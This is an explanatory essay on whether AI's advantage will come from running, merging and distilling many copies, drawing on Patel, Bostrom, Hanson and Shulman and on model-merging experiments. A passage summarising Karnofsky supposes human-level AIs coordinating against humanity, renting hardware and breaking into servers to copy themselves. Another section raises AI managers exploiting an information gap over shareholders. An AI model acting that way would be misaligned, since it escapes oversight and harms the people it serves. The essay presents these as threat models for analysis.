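# Will AI's advantage over humans come from copying, merging and shared learning?

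## Patel's essay on fully automated firms and what it claims

AI's collective advantages are abilities that AI systems have, or may gain, because they are software. Their owners can run many copies of one system at once and may be able to pool what the copies learn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed several of these abilities, among other advantages, in *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* that people who think about human-level AI pay too much attention to how clever each system will be and far too little to what many copies could do together.

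A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a large neural network. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model after training. The model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or task. A chatbot service runs many instances of the same weights at once, and an instance normally leaves the weights unchanged. Copying means running more instances of the same weights, which is everyday practice. Merging means putting what several instances have learned back into one model, which is much less settled.

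Patel imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI that can do basically anything a person can. The essay came out of a collaboration with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and Patel was only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. It covers copying, merging, scaling, distillation and evolution, and some of these five parts could be right even if the overall picture is wrong.

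### Copying and scaling

Companies today find it slow and expensive to recruit and train talented people. Patel asks what would happen if Google could instead run a million AI engineers, each with the skill, judgment and unwritten know-how of Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of the company's most celebrated engineers. If training costs T and N copies use it, each copy's share is T/N, so an extra billion dollars of training for a million engineers comes to a thousand dollars each. Patel therefore expects the copies to have the equivalent of doctorates in every relevant field and a close knowledge of every system the company runs. Whole teams could be copied too, so a company that had something like the early SpaceX team could set it to work on a thousand projects at once.

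Management would change even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer's message. Patel holds that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what happens when someone who acts on another's behalf has different aims or poorer judgment. Bostrom calls this kind of workforce a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, in his list of digital advantages, which is reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

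Copying an AI requires little beyond the weights and enough chips. The closest thing human firms have is the franchise, which reproduces the manual and the menu but needs a new manager for every restaurant. An AI copy has only what training put into the weights and whatever text it is given, so an AI engineer can have ten years' feel for Google's systems only if someone finds a way to train that into the model. That probably requires continual learning, in which a model retains what it learns from experience after deployment. The claim that copies share aims also requires more than identical weights. Copies share a goal if they all want Google's profits to rise, but not if each wants the budget for its own project. Bostrom's definition includes the common goal, and Patel more or less assumes it.

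Once another copy of a great engineer costs pennies, the expensive jobs are those that benefit from extra thinking. Patel's clearest example is the chief executive. He suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on inference compute for one central AI, "mega-Sundar". That would buy millions of subjective hours of planning, whereas a board can give a human chief executive analysts and advisers but not more hours in the day. In one scene, mega-Sundar simulates how American competition regulators would react if Google bought eBay, then uses its last five minutes of data-centre time to evaluate 1,000 alternatives.

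Scaling works only if decisions keep improving as compute grows. For a mathematical proof, a checker can pick out a good attempt from a thousand. Nobody has such a checker for acquisitions, and simulated regulators are only as good as the model's predictions of how real ones behave. Patel doesn't estimate how fast the returns diminish, saying only that the right amount to spend is certainly more than one billion dollars.

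### Merging and distillation

Pichai learns about Google from filtered reports, dashboards and meetings, while Mega-Sundar, in Patel's account, would learn from everything its copies had seen, much as Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. The simplest method is weight averaging, in which each copy adjusts its own weights as it learns and the central model takes the mean of the adjustments. Geoffrey Hinton has pointed to this sharing of weights as an advantage over brains. Patel considers plain averaging naive and expects more efficient methods. Copies might write summaries or exchange latent representations, the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers before it produces a word. The firm might also edit the weights directly to encode a particular insight.

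These routes have different requirements. Summaries already work, but they are filtered reports, like those that leave Pichai with an incomplete picture. Exchanging latent representations requires the sender and receiver to use the same internal code. Editing weights requires knowing where in the network a piece of knowledge is stored and what else depends on it. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that periodically synchronize their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. In the same passage, as AI Impacts reprints it, he warns that direct transfer needs standardized formats and would not work between every pair of machine minds. Copies of one model start with a common format, but Patel cites no experiments on whether they keep it as they learn different things.

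Learning from every copy would also take a lot of compute. By a common rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it. A central model that trained on everything its copies had read and written would therefore use about three times as much compute as the copies did, and more if it were larger than they are. Patel writes as if the firm could preserve every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies and give all of it due consideration. That seems too strong, partly for a reason given in a footnote to the essay. It may be better for AIs to keep communicating in tokens, because a narrow channel forces them to compress information into insight.

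Human firms have no strict counterpart to merging, only teaching, which takes years. Patel says that top achievers in many fields are getting older, maybe because it takes longer to reach the frontier of knowledge. He also says that cities full of talented people are so productive simply because knowledge spreads slightly better there.

Distillation is an established technique in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another. In Patel's essay, mega-Sundar constantly sends out specialized distilled copies and reabsorbs what they learn. A distilled data-centre operator, for example, would understand every component in the cluster. Patel guesses that the copies will differ mainly in skills, which take up many weights, and will share most of their factual knowledge, which takes up few. Llama-7B, a small model with about 7 billion weights, already stores more knowledge about particle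 physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. If a human-level model has more than a trillion weights, a full stock of common facts would fill less than 1% of it. Human firms also specialize, but each new specialist has to go through the training again and doesn't also gain the knowledge of other fields.

### Firms that reproduce

Patel considers evolution the most profound difference between the two kinds of firm. He takes the argument from the essayist Gwern Branwen. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern asks why the descendants of the best-run company have not taken over every industry, given that some companies are persistently much better run than others. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and companies have only the first two. When a large company spins off a division, the result may be nothing like the parent. *No Evolutions for Corporations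 or Nanodevices* attributes this to the fact that much of a company's personality comes from its key officers, and chief executives cannot be copied.

Both essays appeal to Price's equation, which makes the point exact. Let z be some trait of a company, such as efficiency, and w the number of its offspring. Then

mean(w) × change in mean(z) = Cov(w, z) + mean(w × Δz),

where Δz is the difference between offspring and parent. The covariance is the push from selection. If offspring resemble their parents no more than they resemble any other company, the last term cancels it and the average does not move, however fierce the competition.

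An automated firm would consist largely of files, so its owner could copy the weights, records and reporting lines together. Patel imagines 100 copies of an AI Elon Musk, each with $100 million and a different industry to enter. Copying would give firms the replication they now lack, but it would not speed up selection. Gwern stresses that a bankruptcy gives only one bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions. The owner also could not copy customers, licences and factories along with the files. Evolution among firms would need many firms, real differences among them, and probably years of trading.

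### How large such a firm would grow

Patel asks whether the first fully automated company would take over the entire economy, since a firm that can copy any talent it needs might have no reason to pay another firm for anything. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because using markets is costly, as buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the open market or leaving it to another firm. The internal cost tends to rise with size, because managers are stretched and put resources in the wrong places. A company run by copies of one manager, who pass information to each other without loss, could grow larger before reaching that limit, so Patel expects firms to become much larger.

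The inference also requires AI to lower the cost of organizing work inside a firm more than the cost of dealing in the market. Coase notes that most inventions change both costs, and if the telephone had lowered market costs more, it would have made firms smaller. AI agents could also compare prices and draft contracts at almost no cost. Patel expects the advantage to lie inside the firm because nothing works better than sending latent representations to an exact copy of yourself, but two companies that license the same model might be able to do that with each other. Economists have not settled the matter, and *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) lists the structure of firms among its open questions.

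Patel does not think a single giant firm is inevitable. His reason is again Gwern's point that internal planning is fast but can go wrong without anyone noticing, so it needs a slow outer check that is hard to fool. In a market economy, profits and losses provide that check. A company that grows too large may keep optimizing its internal measures while they drift away from what customers will pay for.

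The other limit Patel concedes is a conflict of interest between the AI managers and the shareholders. Patel expects it to get worse, because the managers would suddenly know everything about the company while the shareholders would still know roughly nothing. This is in tension with the claim that copying abolishes conflicts of interest, which it is supposed to do between managers and workers. Uniformity could add to the problem, because a group of copies would lack the colleagues with other loyalties whom a dishonest executive in a human company has to get past.

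### Whether more minds means more ideas

Patel also expects the automated firm to be unusually inventive. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as collective brains, where inventions come mostly from ideas that spread, change and combine as people learn from each other. Patel reads thousands of years of history as evidence that population size is the key input to invention.

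The research is more divided than that. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared the tools of 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. It also noted that earlier tests had given conflicting results. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) re-examined the formal models behind the idea and found that population matters much less in them under Herbert Simon's definition of complexity. Henrich, interviewed on Conversations with Tyler, called interconnectedness the key. The Polar Inuit lost valuable tools after losing contact with other Inuit, although their brains had not shrunk.

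Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022) argue in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* that too much connection breeds conformity, so the very close connections between Patel's copies may not be purely an advantage. Very faithful transmission also reduces variety, they argue, and they expect the most from recombining different ideas, which requires variety. In their formal model, N people, each with a limited mental capacity b, must cover M fields between them. A person who specializes reaches skill b in one field but has little in common with colleagues, while someone who learns every field can talk to anybody but reaches only b/M in each.

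AI copies could escape part of this trade-off. A model's b isn't limited by the size of a skull, and specialists distilled from one parent would still have a great deal in common. But a million copies of the same engineer would all start from the same point. Distilling them into specialties would bring back some variety, and so would competition between firms, though frequent merging would tend to remove it.

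### Many minds or one better mind

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which help to sort Patel's claims. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom estimates that at 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein arises once per 10 billion people, 700,000 would be alive there at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by at least as much as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

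Speed helps most with long series of steps that must be done in order. A collective does best on problems that split into parts its members can solve and check separately. Bostrom suspects that some problems have parts too interdependent to split, and that any number of ordinary minds might fail to solve them. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have written a book as good as *In Search of Lost Time*.

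Bostrom's ten digital advantages, as AI Impacts lists them, bear on all three forms. Five concern hardware: faster components (a processor runs at about 2 GHz, while a neuron peaks at about 200 Hz), faster internal communication, more components, more storage, and greater reliability. The other five concern software: ease of editing, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing, and new built-in modules for subjects such as engineering. Only duplicability, goal coordination and memory sharing are plainly collective. Bostrom does not rank the ten. Patel adds the ranking, defends it mainly by contrast with "raw IQ", and says rather little about speed.

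Copying clearly belongs to the collective form, and so does distillation, which gives the collective its division of labour. Evolution can improve a collective's organization, which Bostrom counts as one way to make it more intelligent, along with adding more or better members. Scaling fits less well under Patel's heading. A central AI is a speed superintelligence if it thinks for millions of subjective hours in one long chain, and a collective if thousands of instances each explore a strategy. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective can, at least as well, because it need not divide the task or spend effort on communication. If so, a firm would use many copies mostly when it could not make one instance run any faster.

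Merging is the hard case because it may turn a collective into a single mind. Bostrom thought a collective might become a single intellect, and so a quality superintelligence, as its members became more tightly integrated. Patel also writes that the boundary between instances starts to blur. Suppose that 1,000 copies spend a year in 1,000 different jobs, their lessons go into one set of weights, and the firm then runs one instance of the result by itself. If that instance does all the jobs well, the improvement belongs to that one mind, and the firm keeps it after switching off the other 999. Competence at 1,000 jobs may still fall short of Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which calls for something like the difference that language makes. If the instance does well only while it can consult the others or search their notes, the firm still has a collective.

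Patel's claim that the advantages have nothing to do with raw IQ is therefore right about copying, but it would be wrong about merging if merging worked as well as Patel hopes. A fair test of copying compares many instances with a single instance that has the same total compute, while a fair test of merging compares one instance from before the merge with one from after it.

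## Arguments that numbers are decisive and arguments that intelligence is

### How many copies the training compute could run

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one already has enough chips to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. Suppose that training takes 10^30 operations, and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second to do a person's work in real time. Then

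10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work.

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the same compute would run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute human-level AI would need. His figure for the compute needed to run a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. His training figure is ten times what Cotra expects to be available in 2036, but towards the low end of the report's range for what training might require. A tenfold change in either input changes the answer tenfold, but the training figure could change by more. Using the report's central figure for running a copy would cut the population to 30 million. Yet Karnofsky says that the report's central assumptions,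 taken together, give more than 300 million, so the central training figure must be more than ten times his. Oddly, this implies that the more compute human-level AI takes to train, the more copies its makers can run on the first day.

Estimates based on actual chips do not need the training figure, so they depend most on how much computing each agent uses. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes research at the forecasting group Epoch AI. Li and Bye estimated how many AI chips could be supplied with the fast memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33–171 million agents using the most capable models. Because these agents would also run on nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees.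 The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. The computing needed per agent is also falling. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

These figures count hours, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. They are also upper limits, since companies need chips for other things. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it odd to assume that the cluster used to train a digital researcher would then be used to run millions of copies of it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, allocates 35% of a leading company's compute to research experiments and only 6% to running the AI researchers. In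 that forecast, 6% is still enough to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed.

A population of copies also lacks the range of talent found in a human population of the same size. Among 300 million people, a few are extraordinarily able, as on Bostrom's MegaEarth. Copying one model 300 million times provides many more hours of work, but apart from chance differences between attempts, the best copy is about as good as the original.

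Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids this problem by assuming that the model is already brilliant. In a passage from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that *Counting AGIs* quotes, he expects that the resources used to train the model could run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His numbers are close to Karnofsky's, since 300 million copies become 3 million if thinking 100 times faster takes 100 times as much computing power. But besides being fast, Amodei's copies are geniuses, while Karnofsky's are only as able as people. If such a country cured most diseases, that alone wouldn't show whether the number of copies or their intelligence was responsible.

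### Copies that share goals

Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if they worked together against it. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Keeping their numbers low might not help for long. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with plenty of chips and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that broke into enough servers could start copying itself.

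The argument depends on the copies cooperating, which identical weights do not guarantee. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how cooperation might arise among emulations, which are programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

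Such a group could save each worker's state regularly and identify when the worker was most productive. For every short task, it would start a fresh copy from that moment and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, because no copy would be tired, bored or asleep. The group could also teach a million copies in different ways, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next generation. This is selection rather than merging, because the group would lose whatever the other 999,999 copies learned.

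Deleting copies also protects the group's goals. Its members can exhaustively test a saved copy's loyalties, and a copy that runs for only an hour has little time to change them. Shulman imagines billions of such copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy or a police force. Competition would favour these groups because, when wages barely cover the rent on hardware, a modest productivity advantage is enough to price everyone else out.

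Shulman's method of deleting copies and going back to the same saved state would supply the shared aims that Patel's essay assumes, but whatever a copy has learned is lost when it is deleted. Patel wants mega-Sundar's copies to stay loyal and also to feed everything they learn back into the central model. A central model that keeps changing this way loses the protection of going back to the same saved state.

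The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be "no easy way to merge their minds". A group that keeps restarting from one central copy would therefore innovate less, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that shared values matter so much. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, and property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains that Shulman describes. An emulation could even agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it.

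Hanson's point about merging seems to me the stronger of the two, though he offers it as a possibility and had no experiments to cite. Contracts need someone to enforce them, and Shulman's best cases are piracy, politics and war, where the parties often can't count on a court. Hanson grants that copies of one intensively trained worker could coordinate somewhat more easily, but he sees no reason why this should extend to a whole civilization.

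### An economy that needs only copying

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what an economy of emulations, or "ems", would look like. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Ems trust their clans more than people trust their families. Clans finance their members, negotiate for them and take legal responsibility for them.

Spurs do most of the work. They are copies that start when the workday begins and end or retire by the time it finishes. Many spur tasks take about an hour of the em's own time. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, because nobody has to pay for a worker's rest and leisure, but the em loses the chance to learn from the task. Hanson's ems see a spur that has ended as a part of their lives they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

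Almost all of this requires only copying. Hanson assumes brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganize an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, which leaves little room for merging. Ems can read the surface of each other's minds, but that falls far short of combining a year's experience from a thousand jobs. The economy still doubles every few weeks, largely because factories can produce labour as fast as other capital. Training is cheap for the reason Patel gives, and firms copy whole teams at once. If Hanson is right, copying could transform the economy even if merging never works.

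That result depends on having a good learner to copy. Some ems live for a subjective century or more and gain skill throughout their careers, and spurs branch off from them. Running a language model normally leaves its weights unchanged, so each instance is a spur in Hanson's terms, and there is no counterpart to the long-lived em that learns on the job. Retraining can supply a better original from time to time, but it is a separate and more expensive process.

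Individual ability still matters in Hanson's account. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, he said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. An employer who can have any number of copies of the best candidate has little reason to hire the second best, so small differences in quality become worth more than they are now. Hanson also expects firms to be wary of depending on one clan of copies. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, he warns that such clans could bring more nepotism than families do and match skills to jobs badly.

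### Many workers or fast research

Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked with Patel on the essay about automated firms, agree that AI's advantages will be largely collective. They dispute the idea that a few brilliant AI researchers will set off a sudden leap in technology. They expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary jobs across the economy, and much less from geniuses or from research alone. Both worked at Epoch AI before they and Matthew Barnett, who shares their view, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

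In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Erdil similarly said that excellent leadership helps an army, but will not get it very far if it has only 100 soldiers. In economists' terms, these inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the others can achieve.

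In AI research, a shortage of compute for experiments may limit what extra minds can add. Besiroglu noted that progress in software often matches progress in hardware, and that new algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips. Patel was not convinced that more compute causes the faster software progress, since OpenAI had beaten Google DeepMind with much less of it. He also cited a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make a third of their usual progress. Erdil answered that one researcher with fewer chips can still use discoveries that others make with more. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry loses that much compute, so we can't tell from the survey how far extra minds could make up for missing experiments.

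The same reasoning implies a limit to what numbers can do. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be an enormous supply of one input, but they might still have to wait for laboratories, factories and machines. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is about many workers of many kinds, together with the equipment they need. Erdil thought that a desert city of robot factories building more robot factories was much more plausible than runaway progress in software alone.

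The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo had narrowed by November 2026, when Patel brought them together for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They still disagreed about how much AIs could speed up AI research with a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and he expected AIs' weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data, to disappear soon afterwards.

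In 2025, Erdil's guess for the automation of remote work alone was around 2045. His median date for full automation is now 2040. In the earlier interview, he thought models were still very far from being able to pick up and play an unfamiliar video game from the online store Steam. He now expects them to beat any game on Steam during 2027. He has moved closer to Kokotajlo's view of how fast AI is improving, but he still doubts that research alone can drive the transition.

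Patel has moved further in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he defends his expectation that AI will reach superintelligence by 2030 by helping to build better AI. Copies would still matter on that path because they would do the research, but their work would produce a better mind.

### Whether a group can think what no member could

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) care most about how capable a single mind can become. They hold that a group of minds cannot have thoughts that none of its members could have. For example, nobody expects chimpanzees to design a nuclear reactor, however many of them work together. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length how AI would take off, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson says MIRI's main argument is that someone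 will find a design that lets one artificial mind grow quickly from very stupid to extremely clever. On that view, making a million copies of the stupid version would not matter.

Corporations are a test of whether numbers are decisive, because they already combine thousands of minds. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that they are only in a limited sense, coming closest to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence but falling well short of it. Because the work divides easily, a company can design and build an airliner, which no employee could do alone. To win a chess match, the same company would hire the best player it could find and play about as well as that player.

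*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* rates organizations more highly. It counts them as intelligent because they have something like preferences and a great deal of power to achieve them, especially if one includes their computers. It also reports the contrary view of Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, that organizations are less versatile than a human being. These views can both be right, since an airline is very good at moving people around the world but has no general ability to take on whatever problem comes up.

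A 1999 chess game provides a more direct test. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a World team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Kasparov won, which fits MIRI's view. But the game lasted 62 moves and was close for much of that time, and he said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly. The team had strong advisers, a day for each move and members who shared their analysis, so it played far better than its average member, and perhaps better than any of its regular advisers would have played alone at normal speed. The game is therefore weak evidence that groups add nothing, but better evidence that a large group can still lose to one excellent player.

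Those who think numbers are decisive can reply that human groups are a poor guide to groups of AIs. *The UFAI among us* observes that corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly, and are even worse at combining small clues held by many people. AI copies could send full records in both directions, if they had the compute to read them. A human team also cannot replace its weaker members with copies of its best one. A World team of 50,000 Kasparovs would have no uninformed votes, and its members could divide up the possible lines of play. I would expect it to beat a single Kasparov.

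This answers much of the objection from corporations and committees, whose failures often come from lost information and uneven talent. It is a weaker answer to the claim about thoughts that no member could have. The 50,000 Kasparovs would search more deeply, but they would all judge positions with the same understanding of chess, and a modern chess program would probably still beat them. Copying the best member raises the whole group to that member's level. The members have to build on one another's work to go much higher, which is easier in engineering than in a problem that has to be grasped all at once.

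A reader of the AISafety.info article suggests that human-level minds could get past this limit if they were organized cleverly enough for their exchanges to imitate the workings of a greater mind. In principle this seems right, since people with pencils and enough time could carry out any program step by step, including one that plays better chess than they do. But they would need the program first, and the better chess would come from the program. They would also be far too slow. Fast copies could remove much of the delay, but someone, perhaps the copies themselves, would still have to discover a way of thinking better than the copies' own.

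## Experiments on combining what separate copies have learned

Researchers have since run many experiments that bear on Hanson's doubt about merging. Merging is routine while the copies stay nearly identical, and it often works when they have specialized for a while from the same starting point. The experiments have not come close to testing copies that have each spent a year in a different job.

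### Copies that stay identical

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known argument that digital minds can pool what they learn. No two brains have the same wiring, so a pupil can only imitate what a teacher says and does, which is slow. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, argued that thousands of identical digital copies can instead study thousands of different datasets and share the results by averaging their weight changes. If M copies start with the same weights θ, and copy m's data call for a change Δₘ, every copy adopts

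θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.

In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their weights. *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a viewer's notes on one of his lectures, puts a human sentence at about 100 bits. On these figures, one round of averaging would carry about as much information as ten billion sentences.

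Most large-scale training already combines what separate copies learn. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) describes data-parallel training as the default for large language models. At each step, every copy processes its own share of a batch of text and computes a change to the weights. The system averages these changes, and all the copies apply the same update. In the simplest version, the average is exactly the update that one copy would have computed from the whole batch, so using many copies saves a great deal of time but adds nothing that one copy wouldn't have learned from the same text.

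The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár has objected that sharing helps little if each copy learns little from each experience. A trillion bits is the size of the message, not the amount learned. A footnote in Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) illustrates the difference. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so it has room for only 0.075 bits per token. That is an average of about 75 bits for 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of text, which is less than Hinton's figure for one sentence.

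The objection matters most for rare lessons. If a lesson takes a million examples and each of a million copies sees one, they can all learn it by the end of the day by pooling their updates. But if only one copy ever sees an example, because the lesson concerns one customer's unusual billing system, the others have nothing to add, and averaging dilutes the little that copy learned.

Averaging after every step also needs very fast connections between chips. DiLoCo, a method developed at Google, averages less often. Each copy trains alone for a number of steps, then the system averages the copies' changes, uses the result to update a central model, and sends that model back to every copy. Charles and colleagues tested this on models with 35 million to 10 billion weights, normally averaging every 30 steps and using the same total amount of text for each method. They measured loss, which is lower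 when a model predicts text better. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion weights. At 4 and 10 billion weights, DiLoCo had a lower loss than ordinary training while cutting communication more than a hundredfold.

DiLoCo's central update also carries some momentum from earlier rounds. A single copy trained with that update did better than two, four or eight copies at every model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, so sharing does not explain DiLoCo's advantage. The gap between one copy and several shrank as models grew. The copies were also trained on random portions of the same web text and synchronized every 30 steps, so they had little chance to diverge.

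### Why averaging can fail

Averaging can destroy two models that work perfectly well on their own. Take a tiny network with two hidden units, each a rectifier, which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Let the input weights be (1, −1) and the output weights also (1, −1). The network computes

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x.

A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so its input weights and output weights are both (−1, 1). It also computes f(x) = x. Averaging the two networks gives input and output weights of (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

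The n hidden units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways, and two networks trained from different random starts will almost never end up with the same order. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) describe earlier experiments in which averaging networks with entirely separate training histories caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy. Some researchers have succeeded by rearranging one network's units to match the other's before averaging.

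Copies of one trained model don't have this problem at first, because their units start in the same places. Suppose two copies of the first network learn different things. One learns to double positive inputs, so its output weights become (2, −1), and the other learns to double negative inputs, so its weights become (1, −2). Averaging them gives (1.5, −1.5), which computes 1.5x and keeps half of each change. Adding both changes to the original gives (2, −2), which computes 2x and keeps both in full. But if both copies had learned to double all inputs, adding their changes would give 3x instead of 2x. The right way to combine copies therefore depends on how much of what they learned overlaps, which can't be determined from the number of copies.

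### Averages of the same lesson

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using different training settings. The best of the 72 models labelled 80.38% of the test photographs correctly. A single model made by averaging all 72 scored 79.97%, but one made by adding a model to the average only if it improved accuracy on held-out photographs scored 81.03%. On five sets of unusual images, such as sketches, the average of all 72 scored 51.45% and the best single model 47.83%.

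Wortsman and colleagues explain this by picturing the loss as a landscape over all possible weights. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to end up in the same basin, often on different sides of it, so the point between them can have a lower loss than either.

Companies now use a related method while training a model, merging successive checkpoints, which are saved states of a single run. *WSM* (2025) distinguishes this from merging separate models. ByteDance Seed's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reported significant gains from merging checkpoints in models of different sizes, the largest with more than 100 billion weights. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), averaging recent checkpoints raised accuracy across 12 benchmarks by 2–4 points for much of the run, and the final base model was such an average. The gain shrank towards the end, when training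 took smaller steps and individual checkpoints became less noisy.

Model soups and checkpoint averages are useful, but they mostly cancel out noise in repeated attempts to learn the same thing, whereas Patel's central model would have to combine the different things that separate copies had learned.

### Averages of different lessons

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced the task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it came from. Task arithmetic adds several of these vectors to the original weights, multiplied by a factor that controls their strength. More elaborate methods first drop small changes or resolve cases where two fine-tuned models changed a weight in opposite directions.

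Yadav and colleagues tried these methods on up to eight specialists made from Google's PaLM-2, in sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights. They scored each merged model against the specialists on the specialists' own tasks, with 1 meaning equal performance. For the 8-billion-weight model, going from two specialists to eight cut the score from 0.66 to 0.39. When the specialists were made from a version already trained to follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models generally merged better, and at the largest size plain averaging did about as well as the elaborate methods. On unfamiliar tasks, merges of more than six large specialists beat a single model trained on all the tasks together.

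Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what each additional specialist contributes. They trained specialists in nine subjects, among them algebra, chemistry and coding, and tested 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For a model of a given size, the average loss after merging k specialists followed

loss(k) = floor + A / (k + b),

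where A and b are constants and b is small. Five of the nine specialists were enough for about 85% of the improvement, and six for 90%.

The proposed explanation is that each specialist's change has a part common to all of them and a deviation of its own. Averaging k changes keeps the common part and cuts the variance of the deviations to 1/k. As k grows, the loss therefore approaches a floor set by the common part. Adding specialists can't take the loss below this floor, but using a bigger model lowers the floor.

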